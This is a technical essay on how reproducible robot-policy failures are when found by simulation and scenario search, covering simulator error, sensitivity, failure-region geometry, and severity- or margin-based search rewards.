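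Impacts are harder to reproduce than slow pushes. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three widely used simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. With tuned contact settings, the two best simulators, Drake and Bullet, had average position errors of about 14% and 15% of the cube's width. Their average orientation error was 16.5°, with a standard deviation of about 20°. In some tosses, a small error at impact made the simulated cube slide instead of bounce and come to rest on a different face. Acosta and colleagues attribute the large spread in orientation error to these tosses.

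The friction coefficient that best reproduced the tosses was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, while a tilt test on the real cube gave 0.18. A simulated coefficient of 0.30 may therefore not correspond to a measured 0.30. These values differ by many times the 0.007 margin of the marginal drop, so the choice of simulator alone could determine whether that drop recurs.

### How small differences grow

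A long attempt gives small errors time to grow before they reach a critical contact. The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as

λ = (1/t) log(‖u_t‖ / ‖u₀‖),

where u₀ is the difference between two nearby starting states and u_t is the difference after time t. A positive exponent means that nearby attempts drift apart, and a negative one means that they converge.

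With an exponent of 1 per second, differences grow by a factor of about 148 in 5 seconds. If a gripper has 5 mm of clearance at the end of that time, the initial error can be only about 0.03 mm. Setting up the scene ten times more precisely would delay the error from reaching 5 mm by just 2.3 seconds. With an exponent of −1 per second, an initial error of 5 mm would shrink to about 0.03 mm over the same 5 seconds.

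The exponent depends on the controller as well as the task. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculated exponents for simulated control tasks under policies from three reinforcement-learning algorithms and under a controller that did nothing. The learned policies changed how stable the motion was, and in some tasks made it so sensitive that similar starting states led to very different long-term outcomes.

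Contact can also reduce differences. Ma and Rodriguez simulated repeatedly pushing the block across plywood and dragging it back. They started it from six different angles, and it always settled into a stable direction within 50 cycles. On the real plates, the block tended to return to certain directions on plywood, ABS and Delrin, but they found no stable direction on polyurethane.

### Final-state sensitivity

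Diverging motion changes whether the robot succeeds only if nearby starting states end in different outcomes. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that when a system has several possible final states, predicting which one will occur commonly requires knowing the starting conditions very accurately.

Suppose one knows the starting state only to within a distance ε. The outcome is uncertain if the boundary between outcomes passes within that distance. For small ε, the share of starting states with an uncertain outcome follows

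f(ε) ∝ ε^α.

The exponent α equals the dimension of the space of starting states minus the dimension of the boundary. A smooth curve on a plane gives α = 2 − 1 = 1, so doubling the precision of the setup halves the uncertain share. A fractal boundary has finer structure at every scale, and its α is between 0 and 1. Halving the uncertain share then takes 2^(1/α) times the precision. If α = 0.2, halving the share takes 32 times the precision, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times.

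In *Sudden change in fractality of basin boundary in passive dynamic walking*, Okamoto, Akashi and colleagues (2023) calculated α for a simulated walker with two straight legs and a frictionless hip, which walks down a gentle slope powered only by gravity. They scattered small squares over the possible states just after a foot lands and counted how many contained the boundary between walking on and falling.

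Across four slopes, α ranged from 0.223 to 0.891. Halving the uncertain share would take about 22 times the precision at the lowest α and 2.2 times at the highest. On slopes below about half a degree, the boundary was smooth, with α close to 1.

*Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (2014) attributes the thin, fractal-like set of successful starting states to the instability of an upright leg, which pulls nearby states apart, combined with the abrupt change at each footfall. Over many steps, this stretching and cutting divides the successful states into ever finer strips.

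The walker also shows that irregular motion is different from an unpredictable outcome. On slopes of about 0.9° to 1.1°, its gait can become chaotic, but it keeps walking. At about 0.6°, it settles into a regular gait, although the boundary between walking and falling is already fractal.

These values come from a simple mathematical model. The squares were 0.0001 to 0.0005 wide, or about 0.006° to 0.03° for an angle in radians. Setting a physical leg that precisely for thousands of trials would be very difficult, and nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a robot with a learned policy. A gripper holding a box may not behave like an unpowered walker, and even other models of walking may have differently shaped boundaries.

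If a robot did have a fractal boundary, the reproduction-rate formula would not apply, because such a boundary does not look flat at any scale.

### Switches inside the policy

A policy can turn a small difference in what the camera sees into a large difference in what the robot does. Vision-language-action models, which choose robot actions from images and a written instruction, often generate a short sequence of actions called a chunk. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the model generates the next one.

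*SEAM* (2026) describes a failure that can occur when a gripper could approach an object from above or from the side. Both approaches work, but each chunk of actions starts from a new sample of random noise, so one chunk may begin the approach from above and the next may continue as if the gripper were coming from the side. The robot then follows parts of two incompatible plans, even though the scene has hardly changed.

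Patil and colleagues showed how much the initial noise can affect a robot's route. In a simulated task, a robot had to get past three rows of obstacles to reach a finish line. They tried 300 different noise samples, keeping the noise constant throughout each attempt, and the robot took a wide range of routes through the obstacles.

Long chunks make it harder to switch actions at the right moment. *When to Switch* (2026) finds that action errors within a chunk concentrate around transitions between parts of a task and grow sharply as the chunk gets longer. If the gripper starts to close a moment too early, it may push the box away before the model receives its next observation.

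Updating more often gives the policy more chances to correct itself. If errors grow exponentially at a rate of 2 per second while a chunk runs, they become 7.4 times larger over a one-second chunk, so each new chunk has to remove at least 86% of the error to keep it from building up. If the model generates a new chunk every 0.2 seconds, removing 33% each time is enough.

*From Grounding to Manipulation* (2025) reports that when a WidowX robot arm executed complete chunks of four or five actions, overly large movements accumulated and the arm frequently crashed into its surroundings. Executing only the first action of each chunk solved that problem. One model, NORA-LONG, then put a carrot into a pot in 80% of attempts, but it never completed the tasks with several objects because it always stopped after placing the first one.

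A policy can also stay in one stage of a task for too long. In *APT* (2026), robots had to push clutter aside before grasping a target. π0.5 sometimes kept pushing after the target was exposed, and the paper's own policy occasionally kept pushing after it had grasped the object. *APT* attributes π0.5's errors at this stage to difficulty recognising the target in unfamiliar visual conditions, so a slight change in the image might be enough to trigger or prevent the switch to grasping.

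Changing a setting in the control software can also flip the outcome. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that a different threshold for the gripper command raised success at stacking from 23 to 36 of 64 attempts. The change turned 21 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures.

Some of those 29 changes were probably due to chance, since policies with unchanged weights also gave different outcomes in 28% to 58% of paired runs. But chance alone should have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction, and would rarely produce a split as uneven as 21 to 8 (p = 0.024). Adjusting a single gripper value inside the network changed 24 outcomes, 12 in each direction, which gives no sign of an effect.

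Sensitivity also depends on which condition changes and by how much. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested two models using a robustness score that falls as a model becomes more sensitive. The average score ranged from 30.4 to 90.9 across different action noise settings. A large change in the robot's starting position reduced one model's score to zero, but making the target object 10% or 20% smaller had little effect on either model.

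### Feedback, compliance and second attempts

Many small changes don't affect the outcome because the robot compensates for them. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) disturbed the inputs of vision-language-action models in simulated tabletop tasks and found that robots could follow substantially different paths and still complete the task.

How well a policy recovers depends partly on what it learned in training. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that small errors from motor calibration, communication jitter or delayed motors could cause large failures later in an attempt. The paper attributes this to demonstrations that rarely show a robot recovering from a mistake. Training with deliberately disturbed actions made the policy less sensitive.

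Two policies trained for the same task can also rely on very different physics. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several policies to insert a peg into a hole. Some learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it at a better angle. This worked in simulation but required precise timing and was prone to failure on the real robot.

The researchers therefore tested each policy with noise added to its actions and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on hardware. Repeatability also varied by policy type in Cowling's trials on a low-cost arm, where a diffusion policy was the least repeatable of the four.

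Soft materials can make contact less sensitive to small changes. Acosta and colleagues also compared two simulators against 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot with rubber pads on its feet. The rubber and other flexible parts spread each landing over tens of milliseconds, and a wide range of contact settings reproduced the landings about equally well. The friction setting hardly mattered because the feet mostly stuck to the ground, whereas it did matter in the simulated cube tosses because the cube slid so much.

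Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005), in *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, found that an unpowered walker has a stable gait but can handle only very small disturbances. They argue that a simple rule for moving the swinging leg is enough to keep the walker from falling forward.

A gripper can also try again. If each attempt independently fails 60% of the time, three attempts in a row all fail only 22% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if the policy repeats the same mistake. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that unstable grasps and repetition loops were persistent problems on a low-cost arm, so the policies it tested often tried again without correcting the mistake.

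Even when retries succeed, they only move the failure boundary. If the robot gets up to three independent attempts, its overall failure rate reaches 50% where each attempt fails about 79% of the time. A search for the most likely failure would then tend to stop at this new boundary. The robot would fail less often, but the failures the search returned could still be marginal.

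## Do many robot failures fill broad regions instead?

A gripper too weak to lift more than 1 kg will drop a 2 kg box however the box is placed and whenever the fingers close, and a small change in friction won't prevent the drop. If most failures were like this, an engineer could reproduce almost any of them on hardware, and only a search that targets the edge of the failure region would return brittle ones.

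Most studies of robot policies report how often the policy fails. This doesn't directly measure the width of the failure region, but a high enough failure rate does give some information about it.

### Blocks, strips and points

Software testers have names for the shapes that failing inputs can form. In *Proportional Sampling Strategy*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (1996) distinguished three patterns. Failing inputs lie together in one or a few compact areas in a block pattern, form a narrow band in a strip pattern, and are scattered singly or in tiny clusters in a point pattern.

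A robot's failures could form any of these shapes. The weak gripper's failures form a block. A strip can arise when a finger comes down on the rim of a cup, because a finger slightly further in or out would miss the rim and still grip the wall.

Suppose a box can lie anywhere in a square area 200 mm wide, and the policy fails in 1% of that area. The table compares random failures for three arrangements of that 1%. Each replay shifts the box randomly, with a standard deviation of 2 mm along each axis.

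| Pattern | Failing area | Average margin | Replays that fail again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | one square, 20 mm wide | 3.3 mm | 85% |
| Strip | one band, 2 mm wide and 200 mm long | 0.5 mm | 37% |
| Point | 100 separate squares, 2 mm wide | 0.3 mm | 14% |

A low failure rate therefore does not determine the shape of the failure region, but a high rate limits how brittle the failures can be. If all the conditions of a failing scenario are redrawn at random from the tested range, the new scenario fails with a probability equal to the overall failure rate. Close neighbours usually resemble the original scenario more than random ones do, so they should fail at least that often. If a policy fails in 95% of a range, most failures there must persist under small changes, whatever the region's shape.

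### Kim's trials with a scripted controller

The largest set of trials comes from the ROBOGATE paper of March 2026, whose sole author, Kim, works at a company that offers this kind of validation. In the 10,000 uniform trials mentioned earlier, a simulated Franka arm succeeded 33.3% of the time. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 50 g to 2 kg, and object size from 2 to 12 cm, with up to five obstacles.

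To find the transition between success and failure, Kim then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, kept the span of bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 trials inside the narrower ranges. This time 63.9% succeeded.

Each bin in those ranges averages over all the other parameters, so a mixed success rate doesn't show that individual outcomes are random. In the static gripper model, friction and mass determine the outcome of every scenario, but a mass bin would still show 50% success if half its trials fell on each side of the failure boundary.

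Kim's fitted risk model ranks only 78% of pairs correctly, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because outcomes may be partly random or the model may be too simple. Kim blames randomness and estimates that even a perfectly calibrated model would rank only 85% to 90% correctly. That estimate uses the variation among similar scenarios, which mixes true randomness with differences that the grouping ignored. The fitted boundary is also rough, because the paper's text gives 0.62 as the friction that a 1 kg object needs, while its equation gives 0.82.

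The heavy objects are much better evidence for broad regions. The Franka succeeded in 21.4% of attempts with objects between about 0.94 and 1.23 kg, and the rate fell with each heavier bin, to 6.6% for the heaviest objects. Friction, size, placement and obstacles still varied freely in those trials. An attempt with one of the heaviest objects would therefore still fail about 93% of the time if every other condition were redrawn, so moving the object a few millimetres would hardly ever turn a failure into a success.

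Reach has a similar effect. The UR3e, a smaller arm, succeeded in only 9.6% of its 10,000 trials. Kim attributes this to the arm's 0.50 m reach, which only just extended to the centre of the work area.

Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 industrial scenarios, and all seven failed every time. One of them, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had been further trained on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on LIBERO but in none of the 68 scenarios, which ran in a different simulator. The models failed even with standard objects, lighting and placement, so the failure region included normal conditions.

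Such a total failure may have little to do with the physical conditions. Kim argues that the test setup worked because a scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios. But a scripted controller presumably doesn't use the camera images or the code that converts a model's outputs into joint movements, so its success can't rule out an error in either. If the conversion were wrong, every scenario would fail each time it was rerun in simulation, but none of those failures would have to occur on a real robot.

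### Policies that reach for the usual place

A policy can also fail broadly because it has memorized where things normally are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested three vision-language-action models on altered LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task. They report success rates above 90% on the standard tasks. When they moved the target object, the success of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed beyond a displacement of 0.2 units and stayed at zero. π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units before it also fell to zero. (The paper doesn't define the unit.)

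This failure persists across neighbouring scenarios. The success rate doesn't recover at larger displacements because the gripper moves to the object's usual position instead of its actual one. When Zhou and colleagues removed the object, the model still closed the gripper on the empty spot. Such a policy fails everywhere except in a small area around the training position.

The margin of each of these failures depends on how far the object was moved. At 0.6 units, OpenVLA's failure is 0.4 units from the nearest success, so a slight nudge to the object doesn't change the outcome. A search for the smallest displacement that makes the same policy fail would return a failure just past 0.2 units, which a slight nudge could turn into a success.

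*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven kinds of conditions and tested ten models. The table gives results for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a revised version of OpenVLA. Under the original conditions, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.1%.

| Change | Size | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting position | 0.1 to 0.5 per joint, presumably in radians (6° to 29°) | 6.6% | 37.2% |
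| Camera | up to twice as far away, 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2° to 10° | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Object layout | extra objects, or the target in a new pose | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | new colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | new textures for the room or the table | 78.5% | 92.4% |

π0 failed in 93% of attempts from unusual starting positions, so by the argument above most of those failures must have failing neighbours. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 40% of attempts with a changed camera. That could come from large blocks of bad viewpoints or from many thin strips, and the success rate alone can't distinguish them.

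Repeating each variant would help, but users of the benchmark often don't. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) both ran each variant once. In the second paper, the original and modified versions of a policy had different outcomes on 59 camera variants. The modified version completed 31 of them and the original completed the other 28. Running one unchanged policy twice could produce a similar split.

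Fei and colleagues set the benchmark's difficulty levels by how many of four models completed each variant, so the levels don't measure the size of a change either, and success falls from level to level by construction. They also removed variants that most models could complete. This biases the benchmark towards failure, though the effect looks small, since OpenVLA-OFT's success rate changed by at most about five percentage points in any category.

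Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated attempts with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, clutter, instructions and image noise. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting position for the arm, which the new data didn't include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The failures had filled the conditions missing from the original training, and they mostly persisted in those the new data didn't cover.

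### Hazards in the robot's path

Some failure regions are broad because of simple geometry. A robot hand 10 cm wide hits a cup 8 cm across whenever their centres are less than 9 cm apart sideways as the hand passes. The hand therefore hits any cup whose centre lies within a corridor 18 cm wide along its path.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places hazards such as knives and cups in LIBERO scenes and looks for unsafe behaviour, such as grasping the knife. The search starts with the object near the robot's expected path. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object up to 1 cm closer to where the gripper went and tries again, for at most ten rounds. Across six models, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. For π0, the object's position mattered a good deal, but its orientation made little difference.

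The search stops as soon as the robot does something unsafe, so it can end just inside the edge of a very wide failure region. Suppose the search approaches the 18 cm corridor from outside in steps of 1 cm and overshoots the edge by a random amount of up to one step. If replays shift the cup randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the robot hits the cup again in about 68% of replays. With the cup in the middle of the corridor, the robot would hit it practically every time.

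Zhang and colleagues replayed the optimized scenes on the models they had optimized them for. The unsafe behaviour occurred on the first try in 45.9% to 70.5% of cases, depending on the model. The replays ran in simulation, so when the behaviour did not recur, the cause was randomness in the attempts rather than errors in setting up a real scene.

The scenes also differed in how reliably they caused unsafe acts. For π0.5, 59.3% of scenes caused one on the first try. If every scene had that same chance on each try, 99% would have caused at least one unsafe act in five tries, but only 87.7% did. For OpenVLA, the expected share was 95% and the actual share was 63.7%. Some scenes must therefore have caused unsafe acts much more reliably than average, while others caused none in five tries. A list of failures from a single search can mix scenes deep inside a failure region with scenes near its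 edge and a few that failed by chance.

On a real Franka arm, the team put a knife on the target object or stood cups along the robot's path. They ran ten trials per task, and the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of them. People can't place cups by hand to within a fraction of a millimetre, so the hazardous positions probably covered more than a thin strip.

Other conditions have no natural measure of distance. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a search to find changes in lighting, objects or table colour that make a policy fail. If a red table causes a failure, random errors in the setup won't change the table's colour on the next attempt, so the failure can recur reliably even though nobody can state its margin in millimetres.

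To test a policy that picks up a cube, Sagar and colleagues dimmed a red light over five levels. The policy failed at the two brightest levels and succeeded at the other three. This is consistent with a continuous range of failures above some brightness, but one demonstration per level is weak evidence.

They also prove that a search concentrates near the failure boundary if it earns extra reward for uncertain outcomes. The reward they describe for their search has no such term. It favors failures and penalizes repetition and straying from known cases, so the theorem gives little reason to expect marginal results from this search. Training on the failures the search ranked highest raised one policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, which suggests that it had found systematic weaknesses and not just unlucky attempts.

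### A large region can come close to normal conditions

In both the corridor and the displaced object cases, a broad failure region has an edge nearby. Research on image classifiers explains why this is common when there are many conditions.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Spheres* that if a classifier for points on high-dimensional spheres gets even a small fixed share of them wrong, a typical point lies close to an error. They also proved that this distance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument for real images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They measured how often random noise made a classifier go wrong, and found that the nearest error was roughly as far away as that rate would imply if the decision boundary were flat.

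Let the robot's conditions again be independent standard normal numbers, and let its policy fail with probability p. Define b = −Φ⁻¹(p), the distance from the mean to a flat boundary with that failure rate. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among regions with the same probability, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability when expanded by a fixed distance in all directions. Expanding a flat failure region by b moves its boundary to the mean, so the region then covers half of all scenarios. A failure region of any other shape covers at least half after the same expansion, so at least half of all scenarios lie within b of a failure.

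At a failure rate of 1%, the distance b is 2.33 standard deviations. Whether that is close depends on the number of conditions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and random noise typically moves it by about 388 standard deviations, so an error 2.33 away is extremely close by comparison. With eight conditions, such as mass, friction and pose, a typical scenario is about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so a failure 2.33 away requires a change nearly as large as ordinary variation. Searches over camera images or long sequences of pushes can therefore find failures caused by changes that are tiny compared with ordinary variation, while searches over a few physical settings usually can't.

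The failure region can still be any size. It extends infinitely behind a flat boundary at b, for example. But a search for the most likely failure stops at the nearest point on the boundary, as in the earlier case with a boundary at 3 standard deviations.

### Rare failures cannot be very deep

The same inequality also limits how deep random failures can be. Apply it to the set of successes, which has probability Φ(b). After expanding by a distance t, that set has a probability of at least Φ(b + t), so failures with a margin greater than t have a probability of at most Φ(−b − t). Adding this up over all values of t and dividing by p gives

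average margin ≤ φ(b)/p − b.

The limit equals the average margin for a flat boundary. No other shape with the same failure rate gives a larger average.

| Failure rate | Half of all scenarios lie within this distance of a failure | Largest possible average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 741 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 67% | 0 | 0.98 |
| 93% | 0 | 1.6 |

If a policy fails 1% of the time, the average distance from a failure to the edge of the failure region is at most about a third of a standard deviation of the test conditions, whatever the region's shape. If it fails 93% of the time, that average can be nearly five times as large. These figures don't apply exactly to Kim or the LIBERO tests, which used other distributions.

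A margin of 0.34 standard deviations can still be ample if the physical deviation is small. If the boxes' positions have a standard deviation of 50 mm, the margin is 17 mm, and replays accurate to 2 mm would nearly always reproduce the failure.

The limit also doesn't hold when conditions come in separate groups, like the cardboard and plastic boxes earlier. If one object in a thousand is a transparent bottle that the robot's camera never detects, the policy fails on every such bottle, in any position and under any light. An average over all objects would hide the fact that the policy lacks this skill.

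### Where to expect broad and thin regions

Broad failure regions are most likely where the policy lacks something the task requires. The arm may be too short or the load too heavy, or the training data may never have included the camera angle or starting position. Changing the scenario slightly doesn't remove these causes, so the policy fails in nearby scenarios too.

Many vision-language-action models still fail at high rates once conditions move away from their training data, though newer ones do better. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 66.0% of LIBERO-Plus attempts with a changed starting position and 69.7% with a changed camera, compared with 6.6% and 15.8% for π0. In *RoboSeed*, ABot-M0 completes 96.75% of standard LIBERO attempts and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus attempts, without extra training on the altered scenes. At a failure rate of about 20%, failures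 could still fill broad regions, but the overall rate is too low to prove that they do.

A mature policy for a narrow job should have thinner failure regions. If a gripper has handled the same boxes in the same light for a year and fails once in a thousand attempts, its developers will usually have found and fixed any large failure region within normal conditions. The remaining failures need an unusual combination, such as a box that is slippery, heavy and badly turned, and easing any one of these can be enough to prevent them.

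Engineers don't need an optimizer when a policy fails in two attempts out of three, because a few dozen random trials will find plenty of failures, many of them far from the decision boundary. By the time engineers turn to scenario search, the remaining failures tend to be close to the boundary relative to the spread of conditions, unless there is a kind of object or situation they haven't tested.

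## What changes when the search rewards deeper failures?

A search for the most likely failure stops at the boundary because deeper failures are less likely and get no extra reward. An engineer can change this by adding a reward for depth. The usual choice is to reward severity, so that a box that ends up on the table scores higher than one that slips by a centimetre. This moves the result away from the boundary only if worse outcomes also lie deeper in the failure region.

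### Severity and robustness values

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the box stays at least 10 cm above the table for 5 seconds". Its requirements combine simple conditions of the form h(y) ≥ 0 using operators such as "not", "and", "always" and "until" (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2023). Here y is the system's output at a given moment. For the box, h is its height above the table minus 10 cm.

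Fixed rules then turn a whole run into one robustness value. "Always" takes the lowest value of h over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. For example, the robustness is +2 cm if the lowest point of the box is 12 cm, and −3 cm if it is 7 cm.

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe robustness as the distance from a run to the nearest run with the opposite result. When robustness is zero, an infinitesimal change in the run can flip the result. Their search stops at the first negative value, so it doesn't look for deeper failures.

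Robustness measures distance between outputs, such as heights and positions, and can be unrelated to margin, which measures distance between scenarios. Suppose the gripper lifts a 0.5 kg box to 15 cm and presses on it with 8 newtons per finger, so the box needs a friction coefficient of about 0.307 to stay in place. At 0.306 it slides out of the fingers after 1.8 seconds, and at 0.10 after a tenth of a second. Both boxes end up on the table, with a robustness of −10 cm. The first failure has a margin below 0.001 and the second a margin of about 0.2, but a search that minimizes robustness scores both the same.

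Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues also use time robustness, which measures how far a run would have to shift in time to change the result. This does separate the two boxes, since the first would have to fall about 3 seconds later to pass the test and the second almost 5 seconds later. But a friction coefficient of 0.30 already gives about 4.4 seconds, so nearly the whole range of failing frictions gets almost the same score.

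### When the robot must fail too

A severe violation in simulation can guarantee a failure on the robot even if nobody knows its margin. Suppose the real box's height always stays within ε of its simulated height. If the simulated box sinks to 10 cm − r, the real box can be no higher than 10 cm − r + ε at that moment, which is below the 10 cm limit whenever r is larger than ε. With ε = 1.5 cm, a simulated low point of 8 cm guarantees a failure, but one of 9 cm does not. The argument extends to longer requirements because taking the lowest or highest of several values never increases the largest difference between two runs.

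Real runs also differ from simulated ones in timing. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues call two runs (τ, ε)-close if every output in either run is matched to within ε by the other run less than τ earlier or later. Suppose the simulated and real runs are this close, with τ = 0.1 seconds and ε = 1.5 cm. If the simulated box is at 8 cm after 3 seconds, the real box must drop below 9.5 cm between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds. But if the simulated box first sinks to 8 cm after 4.95 seconds, that doesn't guarantee a real failure, because the real box might not sink that far until 5.04 seconds, after the test has ended. To guarantee a real failure, the simulated violation must be deeper than ε and happen at least τ before the end of the test.

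Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, derived rules for this kind of transfer, which rewrite a requirement that one system satisfies into one that a similar system is guaranteed to satisfy. Such rules can transfer a failure instead of a success if they are applied to the opposite of the requirement, which here is "the box is below 10 cm at some point in the 5 seconds". *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) measures the distance between runs differently. If that distance is δ, its rule widens a time window by 2δ at each end.

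Engineers rarely know ε for a robot that makes contact with objects. The bound has to cover every scenario, including those where the box slips in simulation but holds in reality. If the lift is 15 cm, one such scenario makes ε at least 15 cm. The worst possible violation is a box on the table, which is only 10 cm too low, so no simulated failure can exceed ε. The problem gets worse if a small difference in the camera image leads the policy to approach from another side.

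Testing can't establish the bound with certainty either. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues search for the input on which two systems differ most, but they describe the search as a best effort with probabilistic guarantees. They also note that a model rarely captures all physical phenomena accurately. Their method gives both systems the same starting conditions, which nobody can do exactly on hardware.

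Qin and colleagues replace the fixed bound with one that holds with a stated probability. They estimate it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks the differences between simulation and robot seen in earlier runs. If an engineer tries 19 randomly chosen scenarios both in simulation and on the robot, the chance that a 20th shows a larger difference than any of the 19 is at most 5%.

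That guarantee applies to a 20th scenario chosen in the same way as the others. A scenario search chooses differently, and it may pick a scenario because the simulator is wrong there. Qin and colleagues also define a stricter version that covers the worst input, but estimating it requires finding the largest difference over all possible inputs.

Similar failure rates can't replace the bound. Qin and colleagues point out that two systems can satisfy a requirement about equally often and still behave completely differently in individual runs. If the simulator and the robot each fail in 10% of scenarios, they could be failing in entirely different ones.

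### A reward that combines severity and likelihood

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) added severity to the reward of adaptive stress testing, which normally scores failures only by likelihood. They tested the component of an aircraft's flight management system that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The search chose the waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The component failed if the length it gave for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius.

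Their miss distance is

d = 100 · log(10 feet / largest mismatch),

which is negative for a failure and falls as the mismatch grows. They chose the factor of 100 to give d a range similar to that of the log-likelihood, so that likelihood would not dominate the reward. A route scores log p − d, where p is its likelihood, and a failing route has this score multiplied by 100.

This formula strongly discourages marginal failures, perhaps by accident. Because the log-likelihood is negative, multiplying by 100 can make a mild failure score far worse than a near miss. For a route with a log-likelihood of −200, a mismatch of 9 feet scores about −211, while 11 feet scores about −19,000. The score becomes positive only above about 74 feet, and a mismatch of 100 feet scores about +3,000.

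Each method could test 5,000 routes. Adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures, compared with 5 from random sampling and 24 from the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best results so far. The failures from adaptive stress testing were also reported to be about 13 times as likely as those from random sampling. The combined reward therefore didn't lead to less likely failures than random sampling, but Moss and colleagues didn't compare it with a search that rewarded likelihood alone.

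The most severe mismatch was only about 22% larger than the worst of the five random ones, while a typical random route had a mismatch of about 2 inches. The mismatch therefore seems to jump when a failure occurs instead of growing steadily towards it, so we can infer little about margin from severity. Moss and colleagues call the miss distance "a noisy measurement of the actual distance to a failure event".

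A severe failure can occupy a thin region. In one example, two successive waypoints lay about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end, roughly 1,800 times the allowed mismatch. But successive waypoints in the test are normally around 50 nautical miles apart, so only a thin slice of flight plans contains two this close.

### What a margin costs in likelihood

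If an engineer could measure margin directly, the objective could be log-likelihood plus λ times margin, where λ sets the reward for depth. For standard normal conditions and a flat boundary at distance β from the mean, the best scenario with margin m lies straight out from the mean, at distance β + m. Leaving out a constant, its score is

−½(β + m)² + λm.

The slope with respect to m is λ − β − m. If λ is at most β, the slope is never positive for a failing scenario, so the optimum stays on the boundary. Above that value, the optimum has a margin of λ − β. The extra depth divides the likelihood by exp(βm + ½m²), compared with the likeliest failure. For β = 3 and a physical deviation of s = 0.3, this gives:

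| Reward λ | Margin of the best scenario | Likelihood compared with the likeliest failure | Reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 0 | the same | 50% |
| 3.25 | 0.25 | 1/2.2 | 80% |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1/5 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 1/33 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3,000 | practically 100% |

A reward of 2.9 would therefore have no effect, while a reward of 4 leads the search to a scenario whose failure is practically certain to recur but which is 33 times less likely to arise. Most of the gain in reproduction comes from the first half of a standard deviation, which reduces the likelihood by a factor about one-sixth as large.

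When failures are rarer, requiring a deeper one reduces the likelihood by a larger factor. A margin of 1 reduces it by a factor of 4.5 when β is 1 and about 245 when β is 5.

The engineer has to choose λ without knowing β. In this model the best scenario lies at distance λ from the mean, or on the boundary if that is further away. With λ = 4, a policy whose boundary is at 5 yields a failure with no margin. A policy whose boundary is at 1 yields a failure with a margin of 3, which is about 1,800 times less likely than that policy's most likely failure.

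Severity now replaces margin in the objective. If severity grows by k units for each standard deviation of margin, the search leaves the boundary only when λk exceeds β. For the dropped box, severity is the same everywhere past the boundary, so k is zero there and no value of λ makes the search go deeper.

### Averaging over imperfect replays

The search can also obtain a margin by simulating each scenario many times, with small random changes to pose, friction and timing, and minimizing the average success rate. It then looks directly for scenarios that still fail when set up slightly wrong, so it needs no measure of severity or distance.

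The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to alter images and objects so that a classifier would mistake them for something else. Earlier methods found alterations that worked on one exact image but often stopped working after a small change in viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation, which maximizes

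E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

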